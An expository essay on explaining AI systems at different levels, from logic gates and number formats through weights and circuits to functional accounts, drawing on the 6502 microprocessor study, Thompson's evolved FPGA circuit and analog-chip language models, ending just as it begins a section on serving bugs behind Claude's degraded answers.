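# Explaining the behaviour of AI systems from their hardware, weights and computation

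## The levels at which an AI system can be explained

An AI system can be described as a physical machine, a set of numbers fixed by training, a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and something that does a job for its users. Each description supports its own kind of explanation. An engineer may trace a wrong answer to a rounding error on a chip, a researcher may trace it to a group of components inside the program, and a user may attribute it to what the system seemed to be trying to do. These explanations can compete or be parts of one longer explanation, and much of interpretability, the field that studies how AI systems produce their outputs, consists of finding out which. Cognitive scientists have asked the same question about brains since the 1970s, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from them.

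Most of the AI systems discussed here are neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers they multiply by are called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the network.

### A complete record that explains little

Every answer that a network gives has a complete explanation. If the network is a function f with input x and output y, a computer can print every intermediate number on the way from x to y, and the printout is a formal proof that f(x) = y. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the "straightforward explanation". But for a language model with eight billion weights, it contains roughly sixteen billion multiplications and additions per word or word fragment, and a person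 who read them all would still be unable to say why the model gave that answer rather than another.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, finds the record valid as an explanation but faults it for being highly complex and treating every input separately. The record for "unhappiness in French?" does not help explain "sadness in French?", though one would expect a single explanation to cover both. This is why they tie understanding to compression. The recorded positions of a swinging pendulum fill pages, but an equation with the starting conditions replaces them all and also gives the positions that nobody recorded. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file compresses its contents without explaining them.

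Whether a trained network can have an explanation that short is an open question. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) gives reasons for doubt. A programmer can define an image-recognition network in under 100 lines of code and understand every line, but training then sets millions of weights, which hold what the network has learned about cats, dogs and balloons. Three rules are enough to avoid losing at tic-tac-toe, although the game can be played in 255,168 different ways. Nobody has such a list for Go. Lillicrap and Kording think a short explanation is even less likely for systems that deal with the wider world, because most of what such a system has to know consists of particular facts, and they advised neuroscientists to study how brains learn instead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand the algorithms in networks that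 generalise, but they offer no argument for this. The two positions are partly compatible, because a network could store a million facts that nobody can shorten and still retrieve all of them by one procedure that somebody can describe.

### One request, down to the chip and back

Suppose a user types "unhappiness in French?" into a chat program and a moment later reads "malheur".

The program first puts the text into the format used in the model's training, with markers for the start and end of the user's turn. A tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens, which are strings of characters such as words, pieces of words and punctuation, and replaces each token with a number. The network receives only these numbers. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them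 with 359, 71 and 66291.

Each number picks out one row from a large table of weights, and that row, often several thousand numbers long, is the token's starting vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into a token's vector. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. A feed-forward step then works on each vector separately. The numbers the network computes from its weights and a particular input are its activations.

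After the last layer the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities p:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting outside the network. If three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, and about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. Lowering T therefore makes the leading candidate more likely to be chosen without changing the network. The program draws one token according to these probabilities (or takes the top one), adds it to the text and runs the network again for the next. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the model, which produces a distribution over next tokens, from the system around it, which samples, may call tools and may run several models together. Users get their answers from the system rather than directly from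 the network.

Number formats and chips are the next level down. A chip stores each weight and activation in a fixed number of bits, often sixteen or fewer, so it has to round most results. This rounding can make a sum depend slightly on the order of the additions, which compilers and serving software determine. Logic gates are the lowest level, and they follow rules that, as Keller and Eisenmann remark, anyone can easily understand.

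From the bottom up, the switching of gates amounts to a multiplication, and many multiplications amount to an attention step. The layers together produce a probability distribution, sampling from it gives a token, and the tokens spell a French word. Each level leaves out detail and introduces a term that had no use at the level below. No gate has anything to do with French, for example. At some level "translating" becomes the right word for what the system is doing, but the straightforward explanation doesn't show which.

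The items on this path also have different origins. Training sets the weights, which are the table of starting vectors, the matrices inside the attention and feed-forward steps, and the final scoring matrix. People design the computational structure that uses these weights, which consists of the input format, the number and order of the layers, and the form of the attention step. The chips, number formats, compilers and serving software make up the implementation, which carries out the computation. The tokenizer is a mixed case because a program derives its pieces from counts over a body of text, but developers run that program before training and then keep the pieces fixed.

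### Mechanisms and functions

A mechanistic explanation names the parts of a system, what each part does, and how the parts work together to produce the behaviour. The philosophers Machamer, Darden and Craver gave the classic version in 2000 in terms of entities, activities and organisation. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) applies it to neural networks and criticises a great many studies for identifying only the entities. Researchers find a component whose removal changes the behaviour and report its location, but leave open what it does or what comes before and after it. Such causal findings are often hard to obtain, but they describe only part of the mechanism.

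A general law also differs from a mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a metal rod that lengthens when heated. The law "All metals expand when heated" is true and covers the rod. The mechanism is that the rod's atoms vibrate more vigorously and so sit further apart on average.

A functional explanation accounts for behaviour by the task, role or aim that a system or part serves, without specifying the physical means. Robert Cummins described one important form of it in *Functional Analysis* (1975). The analyst explains a complicated capacity by breaking it down into simpler ones and specifying how they are organised to produce it. For example, an assembly line can turn out a finished product because each station can do one small job and the stations work in the right order. For Cummins, the function of a part is whatever it contributes to the capacity under analysis, so functions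 depend on the question being asked. The heart is a pump for someone who asks how blood circulates. The capacity to answer "unhappiness in French?" might break down into recognising a request for translation, identifying the target language, finding the meaning of the word and choosing a French word with that meaning. This analysis doesn't mention layers or weights, and it would apply about as well to a bilingual person.

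Another kind of functional explanation cites the task that selection or training favoured. Hearts exist because ancestors whose hearts pumped blood survived to have offspring. A language model translates because training kept the changes to its weights that improved its predictions of text, and text includes translations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanations by purpose "telic" and place them outside mechanistic interpretability, because stating a purpose does not trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. What a network was trained for is also a poor guide to what it can do, since, as Keller and Eisenmann point out, models show abilities that researchers failed to predict from the training objective, the data and the architecture. Philosophers disagree about whether a functional explanation, by history or by capacity, is adequate without an account of the underlying mechanism.

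### Marr's three levels

The best-known scheme for sorting such explanations comes from David Marr, the neuroscientist who wrote *Vision* (1982). *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains it using the example of a supermarket cash register.

At the computational level, the cash register performs addition. Explaining it at this level also means showing why addition is the right operation. Addition suits a shop because the bill should not depend on the order in which goods reach the till, and buying nothing should cost nothing. Poggio, who worked out an early version of the levels with Marr, recalls that the top level was "behaviour" until Marr insisted on "computation".

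The algorithmic level describes how the machine represents numbers and the steps it uses to add them. Given 89 + 12, a decimal machine adds 9 and 2, writes 1 and carries 1, then adds 8, 1 and the carried 1 to get 10, so the result is 101. A binary machine adds 1011001 and 0001100 to get 1100101, which is the same number, but with different carries.

The implementation level is the physical hardware, such as gears or silicon. A builder can make either a decimal adder or a binary adder from each material. Different mechanisms can therefore carry out the same function, which philosophers call multiple realisation.

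Because of multiple realisation, a successful account at the top level establishes little about the levels below. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate over language models and linguistics, reports two commentaries arguing that a model's match with human behaviour in sentence processing does not by itself permit any conclusion about the algorithm or tissue in human brains. Conversely, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that symbolic rules can remain a good account of what a mind or network computes even if nothing inside it works by manipulating symbols.

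Marr's scheme suits the cash register well because somebody designed its algorithm and can state it, but nobody wrote the algorithm a language model uses to translate. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) observe that until someone interprets a trained network, Marr's levels apply to it only trivially, with the vectors as the representations and the whole run from input to output as the algorithm. Describing the network this way only repeats the straightforward explanation in Marr's terms.

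Authors also put the same thing at different levels. Keller and Eisenmann treat the matrix multiplications as the algorithm and the logic gates as the substrate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the multiplications, including the weights, at the implementation level with the hardware. He et al. put neurons and circuits at that level too. Davies and Khakzar report that Hamrick and Mohamed treated the learning procedure as the algorithm and the network's architecture as implementation.

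Part of the confusion arose because Marr dropped a level from his original scheme. In 1976, Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* described four levels, including "mechanisms" between the algorithm and the hardware. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, calls this missing level computational architecture. In an ordinary computer, it is the arrangement of processor and memory that microchips realise and that programs run on. Poggio told Piccinini that Marr dropped the level to keep the scheme simple, and because the architecture of a nervous system can only be learned by studying its single implementation. The second reason doesn't apply to AI, where the same architecture can run on many kinds of chip and the same chip can run many architectures, so an explanation has to make clear which of the two it is about. *From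 cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, also finds that Marr's lowest level combines different kinds of things, and splits it into three.

The weights are the hardest part to assign to a single level. In a network that translates French, the chip stores the weights physically, the algorithm uses them as parameters, and they hold what the network has learned about French. Copying them to another maker's chips mostly preserves the network's behaviour, but replacing them can turn the translator into something else, even if the chip and the architecture stay the same. It is clearer to keep the weights separate from both the implementation and the computational structure, and to treat the algorithm they carry out and the task it serves as still to be discovered.

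### Parts and interventions

The smallest part that researchers usually study is the neuron, a single number in a layer. The network computes it as g(w·x + b), where x is the incoming vector, w and b are weights, and g is a simple function that often sets negative values to zero. Early work tried to explain networks one neuron at a time. Davies and Khakzar list three obstacles to this approach: many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, networks spread one concept over many neurons, and there are millions of neurons to examine.

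Researchers have therefore turned to features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. Directions matter because a network may represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. For example, three features can be represented as arrows in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. If only one feature is active, at strength 1, the readings along the three arrows are 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the right answer. If two features are active together at strength 1, the reading for each is ½ instead of 1. So two dimensions can represent three features with tolerable error, provided that few of them are active at the same time.

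A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network meant to undo this packing. It rewrites a vector of activations as a few active features drawn from a large stock, and training penalises it for reconstructing the original vector badly and for using too many features at once. Ayonrinde and Jaburi caution that the method assumes that features are sparse and add up linearly. Because the method is designed to produce a tidy list of features, getting one is weak evidence for these assumptions.

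A circuit is a set of connected network parts that researchers think performs one sub-task, such as choosing the target language. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) explains why circuits are hard to trace through a deep network. Describing each layer separately does not show how the layers combine, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with depth. If information can pass either through or around each layer, thirty layers allow 2^30 routes, more than a billion.

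Researchers find out what a part does by intervening on it, which means changing it deliberately and observing how the system behaves. Ablation disables a part, for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average. Patching replaces an activation with the one the network computed on another input. For example, researchers might run "unhappiness in German?", save the activations at some layer, and insert them while the network processes the French request. If the network then answers "Unglück", those activations carried the choice of language. Steering adds a chosen direction v to the activations h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. A working "German" direction should make German answers more likely even when the user asked for another language.

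Interventions also help to decide whether a pattern of activations represents anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. An outside classifier must be able to read the property off the activations, removing that information must make the network worse at its task, and patching the information in where it doesn't belong must make the network err in a predictable way. The last condition is the most demanding. Activations contain plenty of information that the network never uses, and a pattern that could never wrongly indicate German for a French request does not represent the language of the request.

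### When two levels connect

Suppose one person describes a cash register as a decimal adder and another describes its wheels. Both descriptions may be accurate, but it is still an open question whether the wheels are what make the machine a decimal adder. Correct sums can't settle this, because a binary machine would give the same sums. Philosophers call this underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several incompatible explanations.

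Two levels connect when a change described at one predicts the change at the other. If the decimal machine's carry from units to tens is broken, the machine gives 89 + 12 as 91 but still gives 23 + 45 as 68. If the binary machine's carry out of the eights column is broken, it gives 89 + 12 as 85. Someone who knows the right algorithm and which part performs each step can predict which sums will fail and by how much. The algorithm should also predict what the parts do. If the decimal account is right, some part must move whenever the units add up to more than nine, and an engineer can look for it. Vilas and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Researchers had long known where the brain's speech circuits were, but they understood what each structure did only after others had proposed the computational steps to look for.

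A connection between levels also has to predict which changes will have no effect. Replacing the register's steel wheels with brass ones should leave every sum the same. An account of the register as an adder that requires steel wheels wrongly treats the material as part of the mechanism.

This criterion is stricter than agreement on outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps also match the network's own, layer by layer. An explanation can meet the criterion partly. It may predict which way an answer will shift but not how far, or hold for short sums and fail for long ones. The precision researchers need depends on their purpose, so a rough connection might be enough for steering a chatbot's tone but useless for a safety guarantee. Formal versions of the criterion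 exist, but the informal one is enough to judge the cases in the following sections, all of which will have to meet it.

Finding where a language model stores a fact may not explain how the model recalls it. Researchers had used interventions to locate factual information in the middle feed-forward layers of a GPT model. Vilas and colleagues cite a later study, by Hase and others, which found that locating a fact this way did not mean that intervening there would edit it effectively. The original finding about location may well be correct, but Vilas and colleagues suspect that the researchers misidentified the layers' role because they lacked a step-by-step account of what the layers do to help produce the answer.

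## Two chips with every part open to inspection

Mistakes about what a part of a language model does are hard to catch, because nobody has a correct account to check them against. Two chips are easier to study. Engineers designed the first, a processor from the 1970s, and can explain it at every level from single transistors to the instructions it carries out. An automatic search produced the second, a small circuit whose whole configuration fits into 1,800 bits. Researchers could inspect and alter any part of either chip, but most of their usual methods still left the main question about it unanswered.

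### A processor studied with the methods of neuroscience

In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. He imagined colleagues obtaining many identical radios, shooting metal particles at them from close range, and noting which damaged component went with which fault. By his standard, someone understands a radio if they can fix a broken one. For *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording wanted a machine closer to a brain in complexity but still fully understood. They chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari Video Game System.

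Another team had already dissolved the casing of several of these chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how the chip's 3,510 active transistors connect. The resulting simulator is accurate enough to run the original games. It tracks the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, which produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each game and analysed the data as they would recordings from a brain.

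The first analysis used an algorithm for finding cell types in nervous systems to sort the transistors in one region by their connections and their distances from each other. One group contained the clocked transistors, which hold a value from one tick to the next. Two other groups worked mostly as inverters, and another controlled the traffic between three registers (small stores that hold one byte each) and a data bus. These regularities are real, but the chip has only one physical kind of transistor. The "types" reflect the circuits around each transistor, and the method provides no way to work out from them what those circuits do.

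For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether the machine still got as far as drawing a game's first frame. Damage to 1,565 of the transistors made no difference, and damage to 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for one game only. (The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

In the tuning study, Jonas and Kording examined what each transistor responds to. Neuroscientists often plot a neuron's firing rate against some property of the stimulus, and a neuron that fires most for, say, vertical lines is said to be tuned to them. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors had strong, clean tuning curves, but Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five they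 displayed have no direct role in setting brightness. The correlation probably arose because both the picture on the screen and the chip's work change between stages of a game.

Recordings from many transistors at once looked even more like recordings from a brain. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms, with a spread of frequencies that some neuroscientists take as a sign of a self-organised state. In the chip, these rhythms are a by-product of the computation. Pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated transistors as independent predicted the joint activity of 64 of them badly. Jonas and Kording also tried Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects results. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers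 in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

The analysis that came closest to the chip's real variables approximated the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a sum of six patterns over time. Jonas and Kording then compared these patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Two of the patterns followed the two phases of the clock, and another followed the signal that switches the processor between reading and writing memory. So the method recovered something important to how the processor works, but they needed the known signals to recognise it. Knowing that a processor has a clock and sometimes writes to memory also explains little about how it runs a game.

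### The Donkey Kong transistor

The 186 transistors in the lesion study are easy to misread. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that one of them is a Donkey Kong transistor because Donkey Kong can't run without it and the other two games can. The causal finding itself is about as secure as such a finding can be, since the experiment intervened on a perfect simulation with no noise.

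All three games run on the same chip. They differ in the program on the cartridge, which the chip reads one instruction at a time. Suppose a transistor matters for only one kind of instruction, and of the three games only Donkey Kong uses that instruction before its first frame. Forcing the transistor on will then stop Donkey Kong and leave the others running. A fourth game that used the instruction would also stop, and Space Invaders might fail a minute later, after it had passed the test. The transistor's job is not specific to Donkey Kong. The lesion study established that a part was necessary under certain conditions, but calling it a Donkey Kong transistor makes a claim about what the part is for.

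Computer science textbooks start their explanation from larger parts. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on the parts that the instruction needs. If the instruction is to add two registers, the decoder connects them to the arithmetic unit, which adds them, and the result goes into a register. The processor then fetches the next instruction, and a later one may write the result to memory. The arithmetic unit contains a byte-wide adder built from one-bit adders. These are built from logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors.

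This account supplies what the recordings lacked. It identifies the right units, since the relation between inputs and outputs can be described for a register or an adder but is uninteresting for most single transistors. It also explains the effects of lesions and predicts the effects of ones nobody has tried. For example, a fault in the adder's carry should disrupt any game's code that depends on a sum with a carry. Finally, it separates the design from the material used to build it. Electrical engineering students learn several ways to build an adder, and the simulated 6502 runs Donkey Kong as software on another computer.

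Jonas and Kording acknowledged that their experiment was a difficult test of the methods. They had recorded the processor only as it started up, and each game triggers many operations at once. They thought the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the processor perform the same operation at every step. They said a better theory would have been the most obvious help, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. They also warned against generalising too readily from a processor to a brain, which is noisy, runs far more slowly and has many kinds of cell.

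### Replies from neuroscience and interpretability

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, took the study as support for their view that causal manipulation doesn't amount to understanding. But they objected to calling ten seconds of a game with no player "behaviour". They argued that even a complete record of a full game played by a person would not have helped without a hypothesis about what the machine has to accomplish. An engineer who wanted to copy the machine would first work out where the figures appear on the screen, how the score changes and what happens when the player moves the joystick, and only then ask how the chip meets these requirements.

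Their best evidence is the barn owl, which finds its prey in the dark by sound. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that a brain could use this difference by sending signals from the two ears down delay lines towards coincidence detectors, cells that fire only when both signals arrive together. A cell fires when the delay on one side exactly makes up for the later arrival on the other, so the sound's direction determines which cell fires. Later experiments largely confirmed the scheme in owls, and the researchers knew to look for delay lines and coincidence detectors. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm and circuit. So the task analysis helped researchers find the owl's mechanism, but they could not use it to settle in advance which mechanism an animal has.

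I don't think the owl case shows that a task analysis would have been enough for the processor.

The cartridge holds the positions of the figures and the rules for scoring, and the same chip could run a spreadsheet equally well. Someone who started from Donkey Kong would end up explaining the program rather than the chip. She would have to compare many programs to see that the chip's own job is to carry out whatever instructions it receives.

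*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, defends the methods by contrasting computers with brains and trained networks. Engineers built the levels of a computer to be independent, so that someone designing a transistor can ignore video games. Correlating transistors with a game therefore reveals little. Brains and trained networks lack this separation. Learning changes the whole system in small steps according to how well the whole performs, which seems to tie internal parts more closely to things in the outside world. The essay cites researchers' success in finding many network units that respond to recognisable concepts, and in predictably changing a network's output by adjusting them.

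Predictable steering is more than Jonas and Kording got from their tuning curves, which gives the essay's argument some support. A list of interpretable units is weaker evidence, because the chip also had transistors with clean tuning, and some interpretability methods give tidy results even on networks with random weights. The essay acknowledges that people understand a microprocessor much better than a language model, and that no one yet has a thorough mechanistic explanation of either brains or language models.

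Other papers have tried to define success. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), which builds on both the radio and the 6502, argues that a summary of a circuit must preserve both which function the circuit computes and how it computes it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) finds that interpretability still lacks general rules for getting from results to claims about mechanisms, and turns to neuroscience because neuroscientists have repeatedly had to ask what they can infer from each kind of observation.

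### A circuit that nobody designed

The 6502 has a textbook because people designed it in layers. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, set out to produce a circuit that nobody had designed that way. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells a computer can rewire by writing bits into its memory. He used a 10-by-10 corner of its cells. Each cell connects only to its four neighbours and can perform a simple logical function, and 1,800 bits set the functions and connections of all 100 cells.

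The chip had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, with a steady output of 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial with a clock, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the two waves have periods of 1 millisecond and 0.1 milliseconds. The cells therefore had to distinguish between periods some hundred thousand times longer than their own delays.

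Thompson began with fifty random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the total output voltage i_t during each burst t. The score was

fitness = (1/10) · | k₁ Σ i_t (1 kHz bursts) − k₂ Σ i_t (10 kHz bursts) |

so a circuit did well if its average output differed between the tones, in either direction. The constants k₁ and k₂ are almost equal. Thompson set them so that a circuit which merely copied its input to its output scored zero, because such circuits had otherwise become a dead end. Strings with higher scores had more offspring, with random changes and some mixing of parents, and the best string always survived unaltered.

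The best of the first fifty circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the leading circuit was basically copying its input. Around generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. The behaviour then improved gradually, though Thompson thought the waveforms at generation 2,550 would still seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 4,100, the behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The run took two to three weeks, and no one decided at any point how the circuit should work.

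To find out which cells the circuit used, Thompson first traced every path that could lead to the output, which left about half of the cells and wires. A program then clamped cells to constant values, one at a time, and kept each clamp that did not worsen performance. Thirty-two cells remained, and a few of them had no connected path to the output. Clamping those in the top-left corner caused small faults, such as stray pulses. Clamping another badly damaged performance, although its function output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears on a wiring diagram.

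The circuit's behaviour also depended on the chip's temperature. It worked perfectly across the range of about ten degrees, around 31 °C, that the chip had experienced during the run. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop out for brief periods. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, stray pulses appeared during the 1 kHz tone. Warming had raised the frequency at which the circuit divided high tones from low ones, and cooling had lowered it.

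The best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness when he loaded the same bits into another region of the same chip. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and a hundred more generations restored perfect performance. The best circuit also did worse on a second, nominally identical chip. Every copy of its 1,800 bits was exact, so the bits alone do not account for the behaviour.

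### Timing a pulse with a circuit at rest

Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later tried to explain how the circuit tells the tones apart. They began with the working assumption that every cell was an ordinary logic gate, and drew the logic diagram. It had three parts, A, B and C, with feedback loops in which a gate's output eventually returns to its own input. Digital designers restrict such loops to fixed moments so that the gates have time to settle. The loops in the evolved circuit could run at any time, and keeping signals circulating in them seemed a plausible way to measure time.

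The diagram ruled this out for half of every cycle. When the input is high, it forces certain gates to a fixed output whatever their other inputs are, just as an OR gate outputs 1 whenever one of its inputs is 1. These gates in turn fix the outputs of the gates after them, and within 20 nanoseconds all the loops in A and B are broken. Both parts then stay frozen until the input goes low. Part C holds the output, and measurements showed that it also stays frozen while the input is high.

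Next they tested single pulses. The output changed only when the input fell from high to low. It went high if the pulse had been short, like the 50-microsecond pulses of a 10 kHz square wave, and low if the pulse had been long, like the 500-microsecond pulses of a 1 kHz wave. The output settled within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. The length of the low phases made no difference.

The circuit comes to rest 20 nanoseconds into the pulse and does nothing for the next 50 or 500 microseconds, yet its output immediately afterwards depends on how long it was at rest. Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity. The chip's power consumption, which rises when voltages change, fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to the chip's external pins. This sometimes ruined the circuit's behaviour, but they managed to observe at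 least one signal from every loop while the circuit still worked, and saw no activity during the pulse. Very brief spikes might have escaped this check, so they built a spike detector from two spare cells, but it detected none.

They then tried to reproduce the circuit in simulation. Its gates also froze within tens of nanoseconds, but it never told the tones apart, however they varied the delays and stray capacitances. They also built the circuit from separate chips, imitating how the array makes its gates and matching the relative delays, but this version failed too.

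Thompson and Layzell found a clue in one of the circuit's ancestors, the first in the run to respond to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. The output of its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits have identical logic diagrams. The mutations had changed only details such as where a cell took an input that its function ignored, which should make no difference to a logic gate.

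Thompson and Layzell worked out most of the mechanism from this. When the pulse ends, part A is released and starts to oscillate in one of two ways. Parts B and C turn the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation into a steady high or low output, and the delays on the connections from A are critical. The mysterious unconnected cells lie on or next to these connections, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. They successfully modelled this whole stage.

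They couldn't find what puts A into one starting state after a short pulse and another after a long one. They had ruled out circulating signals and slow self-heating, among other candidates. They guessed that an unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. A leaking charge would fit the temperature results, since silicon leaks faster when it is warm and the timer would then run faster, but this doesn't confirm the guess.

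The partial explanation still had a practical use. An engineer might worry that such a strange circuit would run well for a month and then drift into some other mode. Thompson and Layzell judged this very unlikely, because every high phase resets all the gates to the same logical state. They could make this judgement without knowing how the circuit measures time.

### Why the two records failed differently

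Jonas and Kording had a complete physical record of the 6502, but their analyses missed its function. The function of Thompson's circuit was known from the start, because the fitness score defined it. The circuit's logic diagram showed every gate and connection, but not whatever does the timing.

The diagram implies that clamping a cell with no path to the output is harmless, that the same bits will work on another chip of the same type, and that two circuits with the same diagram behave alike. All three predictions are false. Its prediction that the loops freeze during a pulse is true. The logical description therefore matches the physical one for part of the cycle, but fails when the circuit has to retain a trace of the pulse's length.

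The same kind of diagram works for the 6502 because its designers followed rules that make it work. A transistor can sit at any voltage between off and on, but the rules of digital design give it time to settle fully off or fully on before anything reads it, so small physical differences between chips do not affect the result. The search that produced Thompson's circuit had no such rule and scored only the output. Any physical effect that raised the score could survive, including those no designer would have relied on.

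Like Thompson's circuit, trained neural networks come from a search that scores performance, and no one divided their internal work into modules. But nearly all of them run on digital chips built on the same principle as the 6502, so their weights also work on other machines. Keeping the weights portable in this way takes energy, and some researchers would give up some of that portability to use less.

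### Language models on analog chips

In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called the extreme version of this "mortal computation". On digital computers, a network's weights can be used on another machine if one breaks. Hinton proposed letting networks learn on cheap, low-power hardware whose exact properties vary from one device to the next. The learned weights would then suit only the device they were learned on, and would be useless once it broke. Thompson's circuit is a mild case, since it lost some performance when moved, and a little more evolution restored it.

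Recent work with language models has mostly begun from the opposite end, with weights trained on digital machines. An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as an electrical property of a memory cell and does the multiplication where the weight is stored, which avoids the cost of moving weights back and forth. The stored values are inexact, though, and they can drift. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, model the error in a weight w as

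w′ = w(1 + σZ)

where Z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. At σ = 0.15, about two-thirds of the weights end up within 15% of their intended values. The errors stay the same for a whole run, as they would on a chip that someone has programmed once.

An autoregressive language model writes from left to right, and every token it chooses becomes part of the context for the next. A diffusion language model starts with masked positions and fills them in over many rounds, starting with those it is most confident about. Both kinds were tested on a cluster of sixteen analog chips, which did the large multiplications inside the layers while digital hardware did the rest. On a set of school mathematics problems, the score of the autoregressive model Llama-3 fell from 74.8% to 51.2%, while that of LLaDA, a diffusion model of similar size, fell from 70.2% to 62.8%. The two models differ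 in training data and prompts, so the comparison is loose, but smaller models that Feng and colleagues had matched for scale and training differed in the same direction.

Feng and colleagues propose that an early error does more damage if the model cannot put off the decision. Drawing fresh errors in every round gave no consistent advantage, which counts against the rival explanation that many rounds of filling in average the errors out. They also forced small diffusion models to settle a token early or late, with the same prompt and the same errors. Delaying the choice from the first round to round 8 cut the later mismatches from 0.835 to 0.265 in one model and from 0.85 to 0.30 in another. They conclude that timing contributes, but do not claim that it is the only cause. This work connects hardware to behaviour better than Thompson and Layzell could, because Feng and colleagues start from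 a known physical error and predict how the order of the computation will change its effect.

The harm an error does also depends on where it occurs. Language models store intermediate results for earlier tokens so that later ones can use them. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) found that noise is disproportionately harmful in the stored results for the first and most recent tokens.

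One remedy is to make the weights tolerate differences between chips. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that Büchel and colleagues did this in 2025 by retraining language models on a large scale to account for hardware noise, and that such work had so far used models of one to three billion weights. Thompson had similarly planned to score each of his candidate circuits on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures, so that no circuit could gain an advantage from the quirks of a single chip.

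Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, take an approach closer to Hinton's. They keep the pretrained weights fixed on the analog arrays and train a small set of added weights, which adapt the model both to a new task and to the hardware's imperfections. When multiplications were noisy, their method improved the fine-tuning of two Llama models, the larger of which has eight billion weights. To the extent that the added weights correct for a particular device's errors, nobody could explain what they do from the weights alone, because those errors exist only in that device.

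## Language models whose answers changed while their weights did not

Digital chips can copy a network's weights exactly, but the copies can still behave differently depending on the software and servers that run them. In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, began to report that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three bugs in the software and servers that deliver the model to users, not to its weights. Rounding alone can also change a model's answers, even when the software has no bugs.

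### Three faults in serving Claude

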